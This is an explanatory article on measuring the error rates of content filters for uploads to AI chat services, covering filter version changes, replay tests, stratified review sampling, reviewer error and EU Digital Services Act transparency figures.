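Customers can find it hard to tell whether such a change is good or bad. *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (Lee, 2026) reports that Azure had previously blocked some prompts as high-severity violence but now rated them low, although the settings hadn't changed. One was a question in Korean about whether there was any recent IT news. A lower rating for that prompt is surely an improvement, but Lee also wanted to know whether the filter had become less sensitive to harmful prompts. Microsoft's support staff recommended filter settings and closed the case without publishing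 a cause.

According to Google Cloud's *Set the filter version*, customers can set a Model Armor template to follow "Stable" (the default), follow "Latest", or stay on a numbered version. When Google promotes a new version to Stable, the old one remains available for 90 days, after which templates that still specify it run on the new one. Versions 1 and 2 retire on 17 December 2026, so pinning either one postpones the change only until then.

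A version number doesn't fully identify a filter. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* lists several dated changes under version 3, including an upgrade on 20 July 2026 to the filter for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content. Two log entries marked "v3", one from June and one from August, could come from filters that behave differently. Google's retirement schedule implies that version 3 became Stable only in September, so the July upgrade doesn't show that Google changes versions after calling them Stable. The version numbers also don't cover the filters for sensitive data and malicious web addresses.

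An operator can measure the effect of a new version by replaying a fixed set of labelled files on both. With Model Armor, this takes two templates, one on Stable and one on Latest. If the provider offers only the current version, the operator has to save the old verdicts and scores before the change. Here are invented results for 1,000 violations and 4,000 harmless images:

| | Both versions flag | Only the old version flags | Only the new version flags | Neither flags |
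|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Violations | 882 | 18 | 30 | 70 |
| Harmless images | 130 | 70 | 20 | 3,780 |

Recall rises from 90.0% to 91.2%, and the false positive rate falls from 5% to 3.75%. These rates don't show that 138 verdicts changed, of which 100 are corrections and 38 are new mistakes. The improvement on harmless images is too large to be chance. The improvement on violations is less certain. The new version catches 30 violations that the old one missed and misses 18 that the old one caught, and two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time.

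The operator should review the 18 newly missed violations before accepting the upgrade. Suppose the test set includes 80 self-harm images, and the old version caught 70 of them. The new version misses 14 of those 70 but catches one that the old version missed. Recall for self-harm then falls from 88% to 71%, even though overall recall has risen. The operator could lower the threshold for that category, add another filter, or stay on the old version while it is still available.

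The operator can also use the replay data to recalibrate the filter. If it accepted a false positive rate of 5% before, it can lower the new version's threshold until the rate returns to that level, and the filter will probably catch more than 912 violations.

The operator should run the replay on a schedule as well as before each announced upgrade, to catch changes that the provider doesn't announce. A daily replay is cheap with OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which is free. The replay set stays the same, whereas block rates in live traffic may shift either because the filter changed or because users sent different material. If sending the same files twice normally changes only two or three verdicts, and 40 change between Monday's run and Tuesday's, the operator knows that the filter changed between those two runs.

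## Finding and counting errors in live traffic

In live traffic, nobody knows the right verdict in advance, and wrong blocks are much easier to find than misses. A user whose harmless photograph is blocked will notice and may complain, and the operator can find the picture in a list of blocked uploads. If the filter misses a violation, the uploader has no reason to complain, and the upload sits among millions of harmless ones that the filter also allowed.

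A hypothetical service receives 10 million uploads a day, of which 1 in 10,000 violates the policy. Its filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Filter blocks | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violating uploads | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless uploads | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 10,899 | 9,989,101 | 10,000,000 |

Precision is 900 out of 10,899, or about 8%, because violations are so rare.

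A reviewer who opens blocked uploads at random will find that 11 out of 12 were blocked by mistake. If 1,000 such reviews find 83 real violations, the 95% interval for precision is 6.7% to 10.2%, so the filter correctly blocks between about 735 and 1,110 uploads a day. Only about 1 in 100,000 passed uploads is a violation that the filter missed.

### What a clean random review proves

Suppose reviewers check 10,000 passed uploads, chosen at random. They should expect to find 0.1 misses, so on nine days out of ten they will find none. To see how little that proves, let *p* be the share of passed uploads that are misses. The chance of finding none in *n* reviews is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper limit, which is very close to

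*p* = 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If reviewers find no misses in 10,000 passed uploads, the upper limit is 0.03%, or about 3,000 misses a day among the 9.99 million passed uploads. The filter's recall could then be as low as 900 out of 3,900, or 23%.

Reviewing more uploads improves an estimate of the error rate only slowly. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) calculates how many random reviews it takes to estimate a rate to within 20% of its true value. A rate of 1% takes about 9,500 reviews, and a rate of 0.1% takes about 96,000. By the same formula, a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 9.6 million, which is nearly as many uploads as the service passes in a day.

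### Sampling by score

Many misses scored just below the threshold, so an operator can group the passed uploads by score and sample each group separately. Suppose the highest-scoring 1%, about 100,000 uploads, contains 80 of the 100 misses. Reviewing a random 10,000 of those uploads should turn up about 8 misses.

To estimate the total, the operator scales up the result from each group, or stratum, by its size. If stratum *h* contains *N<sub>h</sub>* uploads, and reviewers check *n<sub>h</sub>* of them and find *x<sub>h</sub>* misses, then

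estimated misses = Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *N<sub>h</sub>* × *x<sub>h</sub>* / *n<sub>h</sub>*.

| Passed uploads | Number | Real misses | Reviewed | Misses found | Estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Top 1% by score | 100,000 | 80 | 10,000 | 8 | 80 |
| Other 99% | 9.89 million | 20 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

On most days, the estimate is about 80. On roughly one day in 50, reviewers find a miss in the low-scoring group, which represents 989 uploads and raises the estimate to about 1,070. The average over many days is the correct 100, but a single day's figure is almost useless. Even when reviewers find no misses in the low-scoring group, it could still contain nearly 3,000 by the rule of three. Sampling by score finds misses that developers can learn from, but it doesn't show that few remain.

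Wei and colleagues give the standard result that the best split of reviews for counting misses makes *n<sub>h</sub>* proportional to *N<sub>h</sub>*√(*p<sub>h</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>h</sub>*)), where *p<sub>h</sub>* is the share of misses in the stratum. Here, that puts 17% of the reviews in the top group and 83% in the rest, where almost all the pictures are harmless. With 20,000 reviews, the typical error in one day's estimate is about 220 misses for a random sample, 140 for an even split and 120 for the best split. The true number is 100, so even with the best split the operator has to combine several weeks of data.

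At 20,000 reviews a day for 30 days, reviewers check about 100,000 images from the top group and 500,000 from the rest. Over that period, they should find around 80 misses in the top group and one in the rest. The estimate is then 100 misses a day, 80 in the top group and 20 in the rest, with a 95% interval of roughly 75 to 190. Estimated recall is therefore 90%, and probably between 83% and 92%. At ten seconds an image, the reviews take about 56 hours of work a day, or seven full-time reviewers.

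A real operator doesn't know where the misses are, so Wei and colleagues recommend dividing the content into equal-sized groups by score, reviewing a small pilot sample from each, and using the results to allocate the remaining reviews. They tested stratified sampling on 1.7 million comments from news sites, and the best version cut reviewing by up to half. On six Reddit forums, it reduced reviewing by between 15% and 42%, compared with about 70% in the worked example. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people make the final judgement.

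Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, gives each item its own chance of selection instead of using groups. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run daily for over a year. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score. If the method were adapted for uploads, a miss that had a 1 in 50 chance of selection would count as 50 misses. At Pinterest, adding the risk score uncovered 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same number of reviews. In a simulation, however, raising the score to the fourth power made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because favouring high scores so strongly gives a few low-scoring violations very large weights.

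Some filters provide no score to sort by. Google Cloud's *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation* includes a sample prompt that asks the model to return "safe" or "unsafe" with its reasoning. It also tells the model, "If you are unsure, say safe." A filter built this way passes the uploads it is unsure about, where mistakes are hardest to find, and gives the operator no score for picking them out. The operator can still sort the passed uploads by another model's score.

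### When the reviewers are wrong

All these estimates assume that reviewers never make mistakes. If *r* is the share of violations they recognise and *f* is the share of harmless items they wrongly mark as violations, a true rate *θ* appears as

measured rate = *rθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*).

When violations are rare, *f* matters far more than *r*. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of violations and wrongly mark 0.1% of harmless uploads. Among 10,000 uploads from the top group, they will mark about 7 real misses and 10 harmless images, which more than doubles the estimate for that group. Among 10,000 from the low-scoring group, they will also mark about 10 harmless images. Each of those represents 989 uploads, so together they add nearly 10,000 false misses a day to the estimate.

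An operator who knows both error rates can reverse the formula:

*θ* = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Dobi and colleagues recommend this correction once *f* reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. But in the low-scoring group the true rate is about 1 in 500,000, so even a tiny error in *f* would be much larger than the rate itself. Rechecking every supposed miss is safer and takes little work, since there are fewer than 30 a day with 10,000 reviews in each group. For its own measurements, Meta may have two people review an item and a third settle any disagreement.

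Checking the supposed misses again won't find violations that the first reviewer let through. To measure *r*, the operator can mix known violations into the reviewers' queue. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes a reference set, labelled by policy experts, that Pinterest uses to check both people and language models.

Disagreement between reviewers may also mean that the policy is unclear. Pinterest's experts typically find that the items its model wrongly flags are borderline under the policy rather than plainly harmless. The operator should publish the rate of disagreement and keep the reviewers' instructions fixed while comparing periods. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes an apparent rise in several kinds of violating content largely to changes in how the company trained reviewers and ran reviews.

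**Screening with a language model.** Pinterest now uses a language model to label its samples, at over a million items a day and less than a tenth of the cost of human review. On the invented service, a model could label a million low-scoring uploads a day, about 2 of which would be violations the filter missed. With the same error rates as the reviewers above, it would flag those 2 and about 1,000 harmless images, and people would check only the flagged items. Without the model, people would have to review about 500,000 of these uploads to find one violation. The model will still miss some violations, and if it resembles the filter, they may be the same ones the filter missed.

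### Signals that arrive without a sample

A live service produces other evidence of errors without anyone drawing a sample. Each kind favours some errors over others.

When the main model refuses to discuss an upload that the filter passed, the filter may have missed a violation. Suppose the filter passes 10 million uploads, including 100 violations it missed, and the model refuses 80 of those violations along with 0.2% of the harmless uploads. Reviewers would find a miss in about 1 of every 250 refusals, compared with 1 in 100,000 passed uploads. But reviewing refusals would not find the other 20 misses, which are the most likely to have produced harmful answers.

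Output-filter hits can reveal some of those 20, but they also include false leads. OpenAI warns that a refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content, so the operator should separate flagged refusals from flagged answers. An output filter will also miss cases where the answer looks innocent, such as when a user asks for a list of the colours in an illegal photograph.

Operators can correct for these biases by using refusals and output hits to divide uploads into strata. Reviewers check a random sample of the uploads that triggered either signal and another of those that triggered neither, and the weighted estimator combines the results. Without the second sample, the operator counts only the misses that another safeguard flagged.

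User reports are less useful to a chat service than to a social network, where many people may see a harmful post. Often only the uploader sees a picture in a private chat, and people rarely report themselves. Even on Pinterest, confirmed user reports correlate only weakly with the measured amount of violating content. Dobi and colleagues note that some users don't report content they were looking for.

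Appeals can reveal wrong blocks but not misses, and only when users file them. If 2% of wrongly blocked users appeal, the invented service will receive about 200 valid appeals a day for its 10,000 wrong blocks. Users may not realize they were blocked if the block looks like an ordinary refusal from the model. The number of successful appeals is therefore a minimum for the number of wrong blocks. Anthropic's successful appeals in the first half of 2026 equalled about 0.4% of its bans, but more of the bans may have been mistaken.

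An operator can also run a second filter on live uploads without acting on its verdicts. If the two filters make independent errors, the total number of violations is approximately

(caught by the first × caught by the second) / caught by both.

Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch, then counting the marked ones in a second catch. Suppose the first filter catches 900 violations, and reviewers confirm that the second catches 800, including 760 that the first also caught. The formula gives 900 × 800 / 760 ≈ 947 violations, or 47 misses, when the first filter really missed 100. The estimate is too low because the two filters tend to overlook the same images. The 40 misses that only the second filter caught are still useful as examples.

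Changes in the block rate reveal new false alarms much more reliably than new misses. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mention a bug in late 2025 that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. On the invented service, a doubling would raise daily blocks from about 10,900 to 20,900, which any monitoring software would notice. If recall fell by half, blocks would drop by only 450, or 4%, which could be mistaken for normal daily variation. Even if the filter stopped recognising violations entirely while its false alarms continued, blocks would drop by just 8%. Seeded test files and replays of a fixed image set are much better at catching this kind of failure.

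Outside testers can find errors that leave no trace in the operator's data, such as a filter never reading a certain file format. They choose cases that are interesting or likely to succeed, so the number of their reports can't be used to estimate the miss rate. A report may concern a single odd picture or a route that carries thousands of uploads a day, so the operator has to find out how much traffic the error affects.

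### Reviewers and users

Reviewing is hard on the people who do it. About 1 in 12 of the invented service's blocked uploads is a real violation, compared with 1 in 1,250 in the top-scoring group of passed uploads, so reviewing blocked uploads to measure precision is more distressing. Operators can blur images until the reviewer chooses to see them clearly, and rotate reviewers between groups. Pinterest limits human review to targeted checks by trained staff. Suspected child abuse material needs separate handling by people authorized to see it.

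Privacy also limits the sample. Meta excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct from its measurements, but private conversations make up most of an AI chat service's traffic. Users may upload medical letters, payslips or family photographs that they never expected a stranger to see.

An operator can reduce the intrusion by choosing the sample as uploads arrive, so that it doesn't have to store a whole day's files. Pinterest's sampling method works on a stream. The software gives each item a weight *w*, draws a random number *U* between 0 and 1, and calculates

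key = −ln(*U*) / *w*.

The sampling method keeps the items with the smallest keys and discards the others as it goes. An item with twice the weight is twice as likely to get the smallest key. To supply 20,000 reviews a day, a service using this method would retain 0.2% of its uploads, which it could delete after review. It would also need the total number of uploads and their scores, but not the pictures. Pinterest restricts access to its samples, limits how long it keeps them and takes no action against users on the basis of the labels.

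Some customers forbid any retention, so their uploads can't enter the sample. The operator should report what share of traffic this excludes, because the filter may not work equally well on the excluded traffic.

### How platforms measure what gets through

Social media companies usually measure prevalence, which Meta defines as the share of content views that were of violating content. Meta's staff label a sample of views, and for some violations they sample more heavily where violations are more likely. For very rare violations, they find too few examples to estimate the rate, so Meta publishes only an upper limit. A random review that finds no errors has the same problem.

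Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports that adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of views on Facebook at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which the company attributes to world events. Prevalence can therefore change even if the filter doesn't. Wei and colleagues point out that an operator also needs the number of violations the filter caught to calculate recall.

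Counting views makes sense for a social network, where one post may reach a million people. A picture in a chat usually has one viewer, so counting uploads is simpler. On the hypothetical service, 100 of the 9.99 million uploads that passed moderation are violations, a prevalence of 0.001%.

Meta also estimates precision, by reviewing a sample of the content it has acted on, as *Precision* (2025) explains. In mid-2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, including decisions by both software and people.

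The same errors can look large or small depending on the denominator. Meta reported for the third quarter of 2025 that about one in ten removals was a mistake, and that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. The invented filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of all uploads, which sounds about as good as Meta's second figure, yet more than nine in ten of its blocks are mistakes. A company that reports wrongful blocks only as a share of all traffic can hide a very imprecise filter.

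### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online intermediaries, including hosting services, social networks and search engines. Article 15 requires them to publish annual reports on their content moderation, with "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of any automated tools. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year. Small companies below that threshold are exempt.

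The law doesn't define "accuracy". In the ordinary technical sense, accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, which means very little when violations are rare. The invented filter's accuracy is 99.90%, but a filter that passed everything would score 99.99%. Wei and colleagues built a simple keyword filter that was nearly 95% accurate in their news-comment test but caught only a third of the toxic comments. They argue that platforms should report precision and recall.

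The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) now requires both, along with accuracy, for each type of moderation system. Platforms may list images, audio, video and text separately but don't have to, so an average across formats can hide a weak image filter. The largest platforms must also break the figures down by official EU language, but that breakdown leaves out content whose violation lies only in the image. Platforms must describe how they calculated the figures and give some measure of users' exposure to violating content, such as its share of views. They must also count the complaints that led them to reverse a decision.

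The largest platforms published their first reports in this format in early 2026, covering the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures from eight of them. If a platform measured its accuracy *a*, precision *p* and recall *r* on the same items, those three numbers also determine what share of the items were violations:

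share of violations = (1 − *a*) / (1 − 2*r* + *r*/*p*).

The last column of the table applies this formula, with ranges where rounding makes a difference.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | At most about 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | At most about 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 3–11% |
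| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 63–86% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Over 100% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 95–98% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | About 75% |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | About 1% |

Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of items. They may be averages over several tools or come from different samples. TikTok's figures imply a set made up almost entirely of violations, where high precision is easy to achieve. The Commission's instructions may have contributed to this, because they call for all three measures "for automatically removed content". Nobody can calculate recall from removed content alone, since the missed violations are in the content that stayed up.

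Taken literally, YouTube's recall for user content means that its automated tools caught 15 in every 10,000 violations, although it reported a recall of 0.9996 for advertisements. Trujillo and colleagues don't explain the difference, and YouTube may have counted something unusual. Anyone who saw only its 98.9% accuracy would have missed the low recall completely. Facebook reported a recall of 0.52 and TikTok 0.938, but these figures can hardly be compared because the two companies evidently measured them on very different mixes of content.

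Trujillo and colleagues found that all eight platforms departed from the Commission's instructions in some way. Only four broke the figures down by language, and Pinterest gave no breakdown at all. The companies' reports also did not match the EU database of individual moderation decisions. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content that broke its terms, but the database held 170,000.

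It is unclear how far these duties apply to AI chat services. The DSA's content moderation rules concern material that a company stores or passes on for its users, and an image that a filter blocks before it reaches a model doesn't clearly fit that description.

OpenAI's moderation guide for developers gives no error rates for its classifier. The OpenAI and Anthropic transparency figures covered earlier count reports, bans and successful appeals, but don't include recall or a false positive rate for uploads. The closest figures are OpenAI's system-card results for its image generators, which come from deliberately difficult test prompts. Other chat services may publish live error rates for uploads. Counts of automated actions can't supply these rates, as the DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* argues about Meta, because an automated system doesn't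 record its own mistakes as mistakes. To measure error rates, someone has to judge a sample of the system's decisions.

### A minimum set of figures

A chat service could report the following for each category of harm, listing photographs and documents separately. The right-hand column gives invented results for a typical month on the service in the worked example, with all categories combined.

| Figure | Example |
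|---|---|
| Uploads received | 300 million |
| Share the filter examined, and number let through unchecked | 100%, none |
| Uploads blocked | 327,000 |
| Precision, from a random sample of blocks | 8.3% (7.9–8.6%), 30,000 reviews |
| False positive rate | 0.10% |
| Estimated misses, from a weighted sample of passed uploads | 100 a day (75–190), 600,000 reviews |
| Recall | 90% (83–92%) |
| Share of traffic excluded from the samples | 12%, customers who forbid retention |
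| Disagreement between reviewers on supposed violations | 15% |
| Appeals received and upheld | 6,300 received, 6,000 upheld |
| Changes to the filter or its thresholds | One new version, on the 14th |

The samples exclude 12% of traffic, so the estimates for the whole service depend on the filter working equally well on that traffic. The operator may be unable to estimate recall lawfully for child abuse material, in which case it should leave that entry blank and explain why. A company worried that detailed figures would help people evade its filter could publish figures for broad categories every six months and give the breakdown by file format only to its auditors.
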